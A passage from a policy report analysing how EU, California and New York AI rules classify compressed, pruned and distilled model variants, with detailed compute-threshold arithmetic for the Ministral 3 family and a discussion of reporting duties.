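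The guidelines show how the European Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind providers or courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission has said that it may amend or withdraw the guidelines as technology and the market develop.

### When an outsider's version becomes a new model

A recital of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory passages before its articles, mentions that people may modify or fine-tune models into new models. The Act does not specify how much a model must change to count as new. The European Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission compares this with its general guidance on product law, under which a product may count as new after important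 changes intended to alter its performance, purpose or type.

The European Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of a significant change. Its general questions and answers page describes exceeding this figure as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. The guidelines are more flexible, since they call the figure indicative and require a case-by-case assessment.

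Rounding a model to 3 bits without retraining it uses no training compute, so it can never meet the compute test. But coarse 3-bit rounding made most of the models tested by Cheng and colleagues useless, which is a significant change in capabilities in any ordinary sense. The Commission probably had other cases in mind, since a copy that no longer works raises neither of the concerns it uses to justify the compute test: the additional data that a modifier would have used, and new systemic risks that the original provider could not have foreseen.

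A copy that still works but refuses fewer harmful requests is a more serious problem. Dhoka and colleagues found that removing some layers greatly reduced refusals in small chat models, but also made the models much less useful. If an outsider did this to a model with systemic risk and repaired its other abilities with a little retraining, the risk could change a great deal with very little compute. The general standard would then support treating the outsider as a provider, but the compute test would not.

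An outsider who becomes a provider can limit the documentation to the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary to the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one has it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the additional duties. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test for becoming a provider at present. It designed the test mainly for the future, when outsiders may use more compute.

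Two compressed Llama 3.1 models show how the result under the EU rule can depend on who compresses the model. Meta produced Llama-3.2-1B, and NVIDIA produced Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth. If the rule is applied to both as an illustration, Meta's variant is part of the original model's lifecycle. NVIDIA didn't develop the original model, and its retraining used far less than a third of the original compute, so it would probably not become a provider under the compute test. However, its variant scored less than half as high as its parent on two benchmarks, which could count as a significant change. If that doesn't count, the variant is neither a new model nor something Meta developed, and the guidelines don't make clear who would have to document it.

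DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raises a different problem because its starting weights came from Alibaba and its teacher model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek is an outside party that modified Alibaba's model if the variant is traced through its weights, but a provider developing a smaller version of its own model if it is traced through distillation. The Commission does not explain which relation should take precedence.

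Sometimes it isn't obvious who the modifier is. A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API chooses the data, but the provider keeps the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and control over the weights may be an important factor. The same reasoning would help identify the modifier when a compression service never gives its customers the compressed file.

### How many models is Ministral 3?

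Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, the nine Ministral 3 models and their parent are one model. Other ways of counting give other totals.

| What is counted | Total for Ministral 3 |
|---|---|
| Large pre-training runs | 1, shared with the parent |
| Published models | 9, plus the parent |
| Sets of weights | 9 in Mistral's list, or 18 with one 4-bit copy of each |
| New models by behaviour | 0 to 3 among the three base models, depending on the threshold |

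The first total covers more than the models named Ministral. Mistral built Mistral Small 3.1 from Mistral Small 3, released two months earlier, so the pre-training run dates back at least to Mistral Small 3. Anything else Mistral has derived from that run is part of the same model, even if it has a different product name and purpose.

Counting sets of weights instead of files avoids counting a model twice when it comes in several files. The total of 18 assumes that someone makes one 4-bit copy of each. The number in circulation is higher if people use several rounding methods, and it has no natural limit. Who makes the copies also matters. A 4-bit copy made by Mistral is the same model under the EU rule, but an identical file made by someone unconnected to Mistral falls under the rules for outsiders.

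Counting models by behaviour requires someone to choose a threshold. For example, a regulator could treat a variant as new if its score on any of the seven benchmarks used earlier to compare the base models differed from a baseline by more than a fixed number of points. The baseline could be the score of the 24-billion-parameter parent or of the next larger release.

| Largest difference allowed | New models compared with the parent | New models compared with the next larger release |
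|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 3 | 2 |
| 13 points | 2 | 0 |
| 30 points | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 13 points, each smaller model would count as the same model as the next size up. The 14B model differs from the parent by at most 11.8 points, the 8B from the 14B by 7.9, and the 3B from the 8B by 12.4. But the 3B model scores 28 points below the parent on MathVista. A developer could make a very different model through a series of small changes, so a behavioural rule would have to specify which model a variant is compared with, as well as the threshold. These thresholds are invented, and the six instruct and reasoning models would need separate comparisons.

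The count has less practical effect on Mistral than it first appears, because Mistral released Ministral 3 under Apache 2.0, a free and open-source licence. The European Commission exempts providers from the technical documentation duties if anyone may freely use, change and redistribute the model, the provider publishes the weights with information on the architecture and use, and the provider does not charge for access. Providers can sell optional services alongside a free download and keep the exemption, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk.

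An exempt provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. One policy can cover all its models, but the provider must publish a summary for each model it places on the market. If the family counts as one model, Mistral needs one summary that covers the parent's training and any data it added for the variants. If the family counts as nine models, Mistral needs nine summaries, and much of their content would be the same.

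### Which compliance date applies?

Mistral released Mistral Small 3.1 in March 2025 and Ministral 3 in December 2025. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, between the two releases. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed several other deadlines, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives August 2027 as the date for older models.

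Paragraph 109 of the guidelines adds that the later date covers those older models for their entire lifecycle. Under paragraph 23, the lifecycle includes everything the provider develops from the pre-training run onward, even after the model is on the market. Together, these paragraphs suggest that Ministral 3 shares its parent's deadline of August 2027, although Mistral released it four months after the duties began. This is an inference, since the Commission does not apply the paragraphs to a family of compressed models or state that new variants get the later date.

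A commentary by the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) gives some support to the inference. When the original provider changes a model, the firm treats the large pre-training run as the central concept and later developments as part of the same model's lifecycle. If an outsider significantly changes an older model after 2 August 2025, however, the firm concludes that the rules should apply to the modified model, though it expects this principle to raise questions in practice. If both points are right, Mistral could release a pruned copy of one of its old models and have until August 2027 to comply, while an outsider who made significant changes would have to comply immediately.

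The Act's wording supports the contrary reading. The later deadline is for models "placed on the market before 2 August 2025", and placing on the market means making a model available there for the first time. Nobody could obtain Ministral 3 before December 2025. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which accompanies the full text of the guidelines, states without qualification that providers must comply for models placed on the market after 2 August 2025. The purpose of the extra time also favours this reading. A provider that trained a model before the rules existed may lack records it would now need, and the Commission accepts that some information about old training data may be impossible to recover. Mistral chose the additional training data for Ministral 3 much later, so it could have kept the necessary records from the start.

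Under the first reading, one could argue that Ministral 3 is not placed on the market separately because it is the same model as its parent. But a provider could then launch new products from an old pre-training run for two years and claim the extra time for all of them. A court might accept the broad lifecycle for continuing duties, because it keeps the provider responsible, but reject it for a deadline, because it would delay that responsibility. The first reading follows more directly from the guidelines, but the second better fits the wording and purpose of the Act, which is binding while the guidelines are not.

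The Commission has been able to fine providers only since 2 August 2026, so the choice of date affects fines for one year at most. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Mistral's technical report shows that Ministral 3 descends from Mistral Small 3.1, which the first reading depends on, but it does not show which deadline Mistral believes applies. A training summary for Ministral 3 published before August 2027 would not show this either, because a provider may comply early. A cautious provider would meet the earlier date, especially if it releases its models under an open-source licence and has less to prepare.

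### New and substantially modified models in US state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, depends more on when a model is deployed than on its lifecycle. It covers frontier models, defined as those trained with a very large amount of compute. A frontier developer, meaning someone who has trained or begun training such a model, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law matters for compressed copies of much larger models than those in the Ministral 3 family. Ministral 3 is far too small to qualify, since even its 24-billion-parameter parent would have needed about 700 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

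SB 53 does not define a substantial modification. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. Developers therefore choose the criterion, but critics can compare it with what the developers release.

Whether a quantised copy counts as a new model depends on how much the rounding changed it. A developer could reasonably decide that an 8-bit copy with no measurable differences needs no new report. That decision would be harder to justify for a 4-bit copy with a different refusal rate, since a large frontier developer's report has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Pruning followed by long retraining changes a model's size, weights and abilities, which would be difficult to call insubstantial.

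A student trained from random weights doesn't fit the phrase "modified version", because none of its weights come from the teacher. It is more naturally a new model, and the developer must report on it only if it is itself a frontier model. A small student could therefore fall outside the law even if it had learned much of what its teacher could do.

| Variant made by the original developer | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
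|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Same model | New report if the change is substantial |
| Pruned and retrained copy | Same model | New report is likely |
| Student trained from random weights | Probably the same model | New report only if the student is a frontier model |

The EU and California rules differ less in practice than the table suggests, because a European provider still has to update its documentation for a variant of the same model. They differ more in how they treat outsiders. Anyone can become a provider under EU law by changing a model enough, but under California law a person who downloads a frontier model and prunes it has usually not trained one, and so has no duty to report, however much the copy differs from the original.

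The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature originally passed it in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Its definition of distillation included training on a larger model's outputs, so a pruned copy would have qualified if the developer had repaired it with such training and the computation had exceeded that cost. Pruning or rounding alone would not have met the definition.

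Later amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, so a duty to report on a pruned or quantised copy in New York probably depends on whether the change is substantial. For a distilled copy, the duty depends on whether the definition now in force still names distillation, and a developer with an expensive student model should check that wording before assuming the outcome is the same as in California. Under Illinois's SB 315, the outcome for each kind of copy depends on whether the definition of a covered model includes derived models, whether modifications trigger a duty, and whether that duty applies to people other than the original developer.

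### Should one entry cover a whole family?

The broad European definition avoids much repeated work. Nine separate files for Ministral 3 would describe the same parent, vision encoder and much of the same training data. A regulator would have to find the few differences among them, and every new 8-bit copy would add another file even if its behaviour had not measurably changed.

The lifecycle rule also prevents a provider from escaping its duties by relabelling a model. Suppose a company prunes a model with systemic risk and releases the result under a new name. If the pruned version were a new model, the company could argue that it took little compute to make and no longer belonged in the strictest category. Under the lifecycle rule, the pruned version remains part of the original model, and the company must keep assessing its risks. A rule based on behaviour would lead to a dispute about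 the threshold for every such release, and Pacchiardi and colleagues found no objective way to set it.

The disadvantage is that very different variants can share one entry. NVIDIA's game-character model, for example, lost nearly all of its parent's ability in competition mathematics, but the two would be one model under the EU rule because NVIDIA made both. A business customer that read a single set of results covering both would learn little about the variant it was buying. The duty to keep documentation up to date helps only if the provider gives separate results for each variant, which the lifecycle paragraphs do not explicitly require. The voluntary Code of Practice covers versions in more detail, but only for models with systemic risk.

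The rule can also reward a provider for presenting a new product as an old one, as the dispute over the August 2027 deadline shows. A provider normally gains nothing by calling a variant a new model. Because the lifecycle does not end while the provider keeps building on the same weights, a company could release products for years without any of them counting as a new model.

Pacchiardi and colleagues asked which changes by the same provider should produce a distinct model with separate duties for the provider, a possibility that the Commission later ruled out. They also examined the Act's rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under that rule, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. They concluded that the rule can't be applied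 directly to general-purpose models, because these have no single intended purpose.

Pacchiardi and colleagues did see some use in planning changes in advance. A provider could describe the compressions it intends to make and show that the model would still comply afterwards. For fine-tuning, this would require a reliable limit on how much a given amount of training can change behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. Quantisation looks more manageable, because the provider can make the copy and test it before release. It could declare an 8-bit and a 4-bit version in the original file, with results for each, and reconsider whether a copy counts as a new model only if it later used a different method or a lower precision.

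## Counting training compute across a family

Several duties in EU and US law apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Whether a variant exceeds that amount often depends on how much of its parent's training compute counts toward its total.

### Thresholds and formulas

In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The EU's AI Act sets a higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses systemic risk.

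Evidence about a model's abilities can override either threshold. The Commission accepts that a model below 10^23 FLOP may, in exceptional cases, be general-purpose if it does a wide range of tasks well, and that a model above 10^23 FLOP may be too narrow to qualify. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can try to show that it isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

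New York's RAISE Act uses a higher figure. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A law firm's briefing, A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, describes the state's compute thresholds as following those of California's SB 53.

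To estimate compute, the Commission suggests the formula introduced earlier, writing P for the number of parameters:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the text, so it understates training on very long sequences, such as Ministral 3's long-context stage. A provider may instead start from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed, and U the fraction of that speed achieved. Providers can use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. Operations count equally regardless of precision, so training in 8 bits saves money but doesn't lower a model's compute total.

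### Which compute a variant inherits

Paragraph 118 of the guidelines contains two definitions of training compute. To find out whether a model has systemic risk, a provider adds up its cumulative compute, which in principle means everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. For a model without systemic risk, only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model" counts. Paragraphs 119 to 122 explain the cumulative total:

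| Compute | Part of the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's own weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes |
| Training other weights that the developer merges into the model or uses to initialise it | Yes |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Evaluating the model | No |
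| Experiments that only taught the developers something | No |

Compute used to generate discarded data counts too. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best 10, the provider must include the compute used to generate all 100.

Inherited compute therefore follows weight ancestry. A pruned copy takes on the compute behind its parent's weights, while a student that starts from random weights takes on none of its teacher's training. (The Commission calls the teacher a "parent model", even if the student has none of its weights.)

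Mistral Small 3.1 provided Ministral 3's starting weights and also served as its teacher, so the compute used to train Mistral Small 3.1 appears to fall under both the inclusion for starting weights and the exclusion for teachers. The inclusion should prevail, because the exclusion makes sense only for compute that reaches the student through teaching. The Commission applies the exclusion even when the teacher and the student are the same model. If the exclusion also cancelled compute that counts for another reason, a developer could train a model, use it as its own teacher, and subtract all of its pre-training compute. Mistral's description also closely matches the inclusion, since *Ministral 3* presents pruning as a way to "initialize the weights of a child model".

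Ministral 3 3B keeps only an eighth of its parent's parameters, but the guidelines contain no rule that would reduce its inherited compute to an eighth. Such a rule would also be hard to justify, because training adjusts all the weights together and nobody can say which operations produced the ones that remain.

*Small LLMs* (2026) shows how much inherited weights can improve a model. A 4-billion-parameter model trained from random weights on 30 billion tokens averaged 55.5% on eight benchmarks. A model of the same size, pruned from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and retrained on 30 billion tokens, averaged 68.6%. Each model's own training took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, so a count that left out the compute used to train Llama-3.1-8B would be about the same for both.

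However, the amount of inherited compute is a poor guide to the size of the advantage. A model pruned from a parent trained on only 200 billion tokens averaged 69.4% after the same retraining. Llama 3 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75 times as many. The benchmarks were fairly simple, and harder ones might well have shown a clearer difference between the two.

### The compute behind Ministral 3 3B

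The 3B model's own training compute is the easiest part to calculate. Training it on 1 to 3 trillion tokens takes between 1.8 × 10^22 and 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 threshold.

*Ministral 3* does not make clear whether the 1 to 3 trillion tokens are counted for each model separately or cumulatively along the cascade. It describes the cascade as a single run through the data with pruning on the way, which would fit 1 trillion tokens per stage. It also does not give the training token count for the 24-billion-parameter parent. The table assumes 10 trillion for the parent, a round number chosen for illustration, and 1 trillion for each later stage.

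| Stage | Assumed tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, 24B | 10 trillion | 1.44 × 10^24 |
| 14B stage | 1 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| 8B stage | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| 3B model's own training | 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| Total | | 1.59 × 10^24 |

On these assumptions, the 3B model's own training is about 1% of its cumulative compute. The three stages after the parent total 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which alone exceeds the lower EU threshold. If each stage used 3 trillion tokens, that total would be 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

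The missing token count hardly affects the legal result. The parent alone would pass 10^23 FLOP after about 700 billion tokens, far fewer than developers now use for a competitive model of its size. It would need 69 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the 36 trillion used to train Qwen3. The family is therefore almost certainly above the threshold for a general-purpose model and below the one for systemic risk.

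It is less clear that the 3B model on its own passes 10^23 FLOP, because the Commission's rule on initial weights mentions only cumulative compute. Under the narrower definition, one could argue that only updates to the 3B model itself count, or that the parent's training counts too because it updated the weights from which the 3B model's were computed. For Mistral, this dispute has largely no practical effect because the lifecycle rule treats the parent and the variant as one model. Even if a court considered the 3B model separately, it could still find the model general-purpose because of its abilities, which range from school science to answering questions about images.

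### The teacher's own work

During distillation, the teacher runs a forward pass to calculate its probabilities for every token the student trains on. This takes only 2 of the formula's 6 FLOP per parameter, because distillation doesn't update the teacher's weights. For a 24-billion-parameter teacher, that comes to 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP per trillion tokens, nearly three times the compute needed to train the 3B student on the same tokens.

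If these forward passes count, the 3B model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 1.5 trillion tokens, even without inheriting any compute. The Commission excludes only the compute used to train a teacher and does not mention the compute used to run one. Its general rule covers all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the forward passes that generate private synthetic data. A teacher's probabilities serve much the same purpose, so the compute used to produce them probably belongs in the cumulative total. In the table above, three stages of teaching would raise the total from 1.59 × 10^24 to about 1.73 × 10^24 FLOP.

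Under the narrower definition, the answer is harder to predict because the student's updates depend directly on the teacher's probabilities, but the teacher's calculations don't themselves update anything.

A provider of a small distilled model could land on either side of 10^23 FLOP depending on which of the two formulas it uses. One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed one-billion-parameter language model that took 370,000 H100 chip-hours to train. Assuming that the chips ran at half their peak speed, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. To get the same result from 6PD, the model would have needed 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as Qwen3. The chips may have run much more slowly than assumed, or they may also have been running a teacher. Measuring chip time includes the teacher's work if both models share the hardware, whereas the parameter formula leaves it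 out.

### Adding up a whole family

Compressing a model adds little to the compute already spent on it. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) gives figures for an NVIDIA family of three sizes, in FLOP per training step. Training each model from scratch would take

4.4 × 10^17 + 2.5 × 10^17 + 1.2 × 10^17 = 8.1 × 10^17

The two smaller models needed only a fortieth as many tokens when NVIDIA pruned them from the largest. Dividing their terms by 40 reduces the total by a factor of 1.8, to about 4.5 × 10^17. The two smaller models account for only 2% of the new total.

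A regulator adding up compute across a family should count the parent's training once. If each of the nine Ministral 3 models inherited 1.44 × 10^24 FLOP, adding the nine figures would give 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. This total is above the threshold for systemic risk, although the real computation was about a ninth of it.

Counting along each line of descent avoids this error, but in a cascade it gives the smallest and generally weakest model the highest total. The 14B model's total is the parent's compute plus that of one stage, the 8B model's includes two stages, and the 3B model's includes all three. If the parent took 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the three stages together took 1.5 × 10^23, the 3B model would pass 10^25 FLOP even though the parent did not.

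If the whole family counts as one model under the lifecycle rule, the provider might have to add up the compute for every variant, especially as the Commission expects providers to monitor compute throughout a model's lifecycle. But the Commission counts compute because it contributes to a model's capabilities, and training a 3B copy adds nothing to the capabilities of the 24B parent. The guidelines don't resolve this. In a case as close as the example, the permitted 30% error would matter more than how the provider adds up the compute.

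If a weak variant inherits more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, its provider can present benchmark results to rebut the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk.

### The one-third criterion for outsiders

An outsider who modifies a model is likely to become the provider of the result if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. With P and D for the original's parameters and training tokens, and p and d for the modified model's, the criterion is

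6pd > (6PD) / 3, or d > (P / p) × (D / 3)

If the model keeps its size, the outsider has to train it on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Pruning raises the number of tokens required, because a smaller model uses less compute per token.

| Outsider's version of a 24B model | Tokens needed, relative to the parent's | If the parent saw 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 24B (same size) | 33% | 3.3 trillion |
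| 14B | 57% | 5.7 trillion |
| 8B | 100% | 10 trillion |
| 3B | 267% | 26.7 trillion |

The Commission made the criterion relative so that it would treat large and small models alike, reasoning that the compute for a given modification grows with the number of parameters. That reasoning holds when a modification leaves the model's size unchanged, but pruning shrinks the model, so the more parameters an outsider removes, the more retraining it can do before it becomes a provider.

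Suppose an outsider downloads Mistral Small 3.1 and repeats the step that produced the 14B model. This is realistic, since NVIDIA has already pruned another Mistral model, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo, to 8 billion parameters (*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, 2024). Training a 14B model on 1 to 3 trillion tokens takes between 8.4 × 10^22 and 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A third of the parent's assumed 1.44 × 10^24 FLOP is 4.8 × 10^23, so the outsider does not meet the criterion. An outsider who trained on 3 trillion tokens would meet it only if the parent had trained on fewer than 5.25 trillion tokens, or fewer than 8.25 trillion if the teacher's forward passes count.

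But the outsider may have no way of knowing how much compute Mistral used. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. The outsider's 14B model passes the lower figure after only 400 billion tokens. Whether the company counts as a provider for the same work could therefore depend on whether Mistral published its token count. An outsider could try to estimate the count from similar models, but a guess of 5 to 15 trillion is much less accurate than the 30% margin of error the Commission asks for.

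Whether a model inherits its parent's compute also affects when an outsider who modifies it becomes a provider. For Ministral 3 3B, the "original" compute could be the model's own 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP or the 1.59 × 10^24 FLOP behind the whole line. The outsider would become a provider after training on about 330 billion tokens in the first case and 29 trillion in the second. Counting only the model's own compute makes it easier for a small model to stay below 10^23 FLOP, but anyone who retrains that model becomes a provider sooner.

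Quantisation after training almost never meets the criterion, even when it involves more than rounding. NVIDIA repaired one of its quantised models with 5 billion tokens of training. Doing the same for a 4-bit copy of the 24B parent would take 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/700 of the amount needed. Reaching even the lower fallback value would take about 230 billion tokens.

Large-scale pruning by outsiders has also stayed far below the threshold. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* gives a figure of 94 billion training tokens for NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, which would take roughly 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP. If the original 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, it took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and NVIDIA used about 0.3% of that.

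Training that uses less than a third of the original model's compute can still change its abilities a great deal. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth of the compute spent on pre-training the base model. If an outsider had done the same training, the resulting model would have been very different from the original but would not have met the one-third criterion. The Commission could still treat the outsider as a provider, since the one-third figure is only an indication of a significant change, but the outsider would have little warning.

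Other lawmakers and researchers have proposed different thresholds. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That compute threshold is 30% of the bill's basic threshold of 10^26, close to the EU's third, but a copy below it would still have been regulated as a "derivative". In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) argue for counting fine-tuning towards a model's total once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They base this figure on a published scaling law, which predicts that 14.4% more compute lowers a model's loss by 2%, the smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable.

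### Distillation as a way around the thresholds

Pistillo and Villalobos describe two ways a developer could use distillation to avoid a compute threshold. It could distil a model that is below the threshold and obtain a student as capable as a larger model that would have exceeded it. Or it could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student that falls below the threshold.

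By one estimate, distillation and similar methods can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to about tenfold. The evidence is mixed. Some comes from game-playing agents that learned from earlier agents. Some comes from student models up to ten times smaller than their teachers, but the difference in size doesn't show that they were equally capable. In the same source's plot comparing language models, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

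Epoch AI makes a related criticism in an article written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter (Google's models are subject to these rules). Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, to run the teacher to produce its probabilities, and to train the student. Epoch AI finds that existing policies typically count only the student's training. One of its examples is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. But DistilBERT started from some of its teacher's layers, so it would inherit the teacher's compute under the Commission's rule on initial weights. The gap in EU law concerns students that start from random weights.

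The Commission deliberately excluded the teacher's training compute from the student's total, which leaves a gap. A company could train a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it internal, and use it to train a student with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Even with the teacher's forward passes included, the student might stay below the 10^25 threshold. The Act may still cover the teacher, because the Commission regards a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product for others. Training the student could be such a process, although the Act exempts models used only for research and development before their release.

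In New York, a company that trains a teacher with more than 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer even if it doesn't release the teacher, because the definition depends on training such a model. If the company is large enough, it must also assess the risks of using the teacher internally. But the student would not be a frontier model, so releasing it would not require a transparency report.

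One of the two remedies Pistillo and Villalobos propose is to cover every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, whether or not anyone released the teacher. This would deal directly with hidden teachers, but it could also burden very small developers. They acknowledge that six people made Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

They also propose dividing the threshold by the compute saved, which would lower the EU's from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP for distilled models. For Ministral 3, this would count the same advantage twice, because the 3B model's cumulative compute already includes its parent's. At 1.59 × 10^24 FLOP, that model would exceed the lowered threshold for the most advanced models despite its small size. A lower threshold makes more sense for students that inherit no weights, though a factor of ten seems too large given the evidence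 for language models.

Epoch AI prefers to supplement compute with other information. It recommends research into better measures of compute, tests of dangerous capabilities using automated benchmarks and human experts, and rules for particular applications or whole companies. Capability tests would identify a strong student model however its developer had trained it. But running them on every variant would be expensive, so a regulator would still need a way to choose which models to test.

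*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which Pistillo also co-wrote, defends compute thresholds as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, an auditor can check it afterwards, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies. The article accepts that compute measures risk imperfectly and that legislators will have to update the thresholds. It cites research suggesting that better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the training compute every nine months would.

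A compute threshold can safely catch some harmless models, because further tests will clear them. Missing a dangerous student model is more serious, because a model below the threshold never reaches those tests. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model based on its capabilities. New York defines a frontier model by compute alone, so what happens to its distillation clause matters more.

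### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature at first adopted something close to the proposal to cover models distilled from large ones. The bill the State Senate received in March 2025 defined a frontier model as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, or any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to one. It set no minimum size or cost for the distilled model, so a very small model could have qualified.

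The final version, printed on 9 June 2025 according to the legislative tracker Open States, added the $5 million minimum cost. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) also counted distillation only if it gave the smaller model capabilities similar or equivalent to its teacher's, so a student that lost much of its teacher's ability could have fallen outside the definition.

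The cost covered only the final training run, at average cloud prices. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the 3B model itself would have cost at most about $60,000. In a cascade, a developer might also have argued that only the last stage was the final run.

The clause would have reached few companies because the bill's duties applied only to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models. The clause would have stopped a large company from hiding a teacher model and releasing its student, but a small company distilling someone else's model would normally have had no duties.

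Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations on large models without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

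The amending act repeals and replaces the original article. The new definition of a frontier model has no distillation clause or minimum cost. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that revenue has replaced compute as the test of whether a developer is large enough for the additional duties. Some published guidance is out of date. A National Law Review summary, apparently written before the amendments passed, still lists distilled models among those the amended law will cover.

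Under the new text, a model's compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. If a developer prunes its own frontier model and retrains it, the parent's compute should still count. For a student trained from random weights, only its own training run counts, so the student falls outside the definition unless that run exceeds 10^26 operations. New York's position is now close to the EU's, in which the parent's compute counts toward a model that reuses its weights but not toward one that is only distilled from it. Hochul's stated objection was to the bill as a whole, so the clause's removal does not show that anyone had judged the clause unworkable.

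## What must be evaluated and reported for each variant

A company whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate it and report the results. Under the EU's lifecycle rule, a variant made by the same company counts as part of the same model, but the rule doesn't specify how many of the parent's results the company can reuse for the variant. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives the most detailed answer. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, but following it isn't conclusive proof. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so it doesn't cover a family as small as Ministral 3.

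### One model in many versions

Samwald and colleagues use the word "model" in two ways. When a company assesses systemic risk, the word covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions that many people use. When a company compares two models to see whether it can skip some duties, the word means a single version of each.

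In the example at the start of this report, a developer tested a 70-billion-parameter parent but served a pruned 4-bit copy. The copy handles every customer request, so many people use it, and a developer that had signed the code would have to include it in the risk assessment. A copy that only a few customers use might not fit any of the three groups, but the list is a minimum, so the developer would still have to include that copy if it added to the risk.

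Before release, the company gives the AI Office a Model Report. The report describes the versions on the market or about to enter it, explains how their risks and safeguards differ, and compares their test scores. One report can cover several models if the assessment of one cannot be understood without the others.

A company must complete a new assessment and update the report before it releases a deliberate change that materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. The examples include further training, new tools and more computation for each answer. Compression isn't among them, but the list is only illustrative. The company may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

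A compressed copy doesn't trigger an immediate update to the report if the original case still holds. The company normally updates the report for its most capable models every six months anyway, so a new 4-bit copy could be in use for months before it appears in a report, unless the company listed it in advance.

### The exemption for similarly safe models

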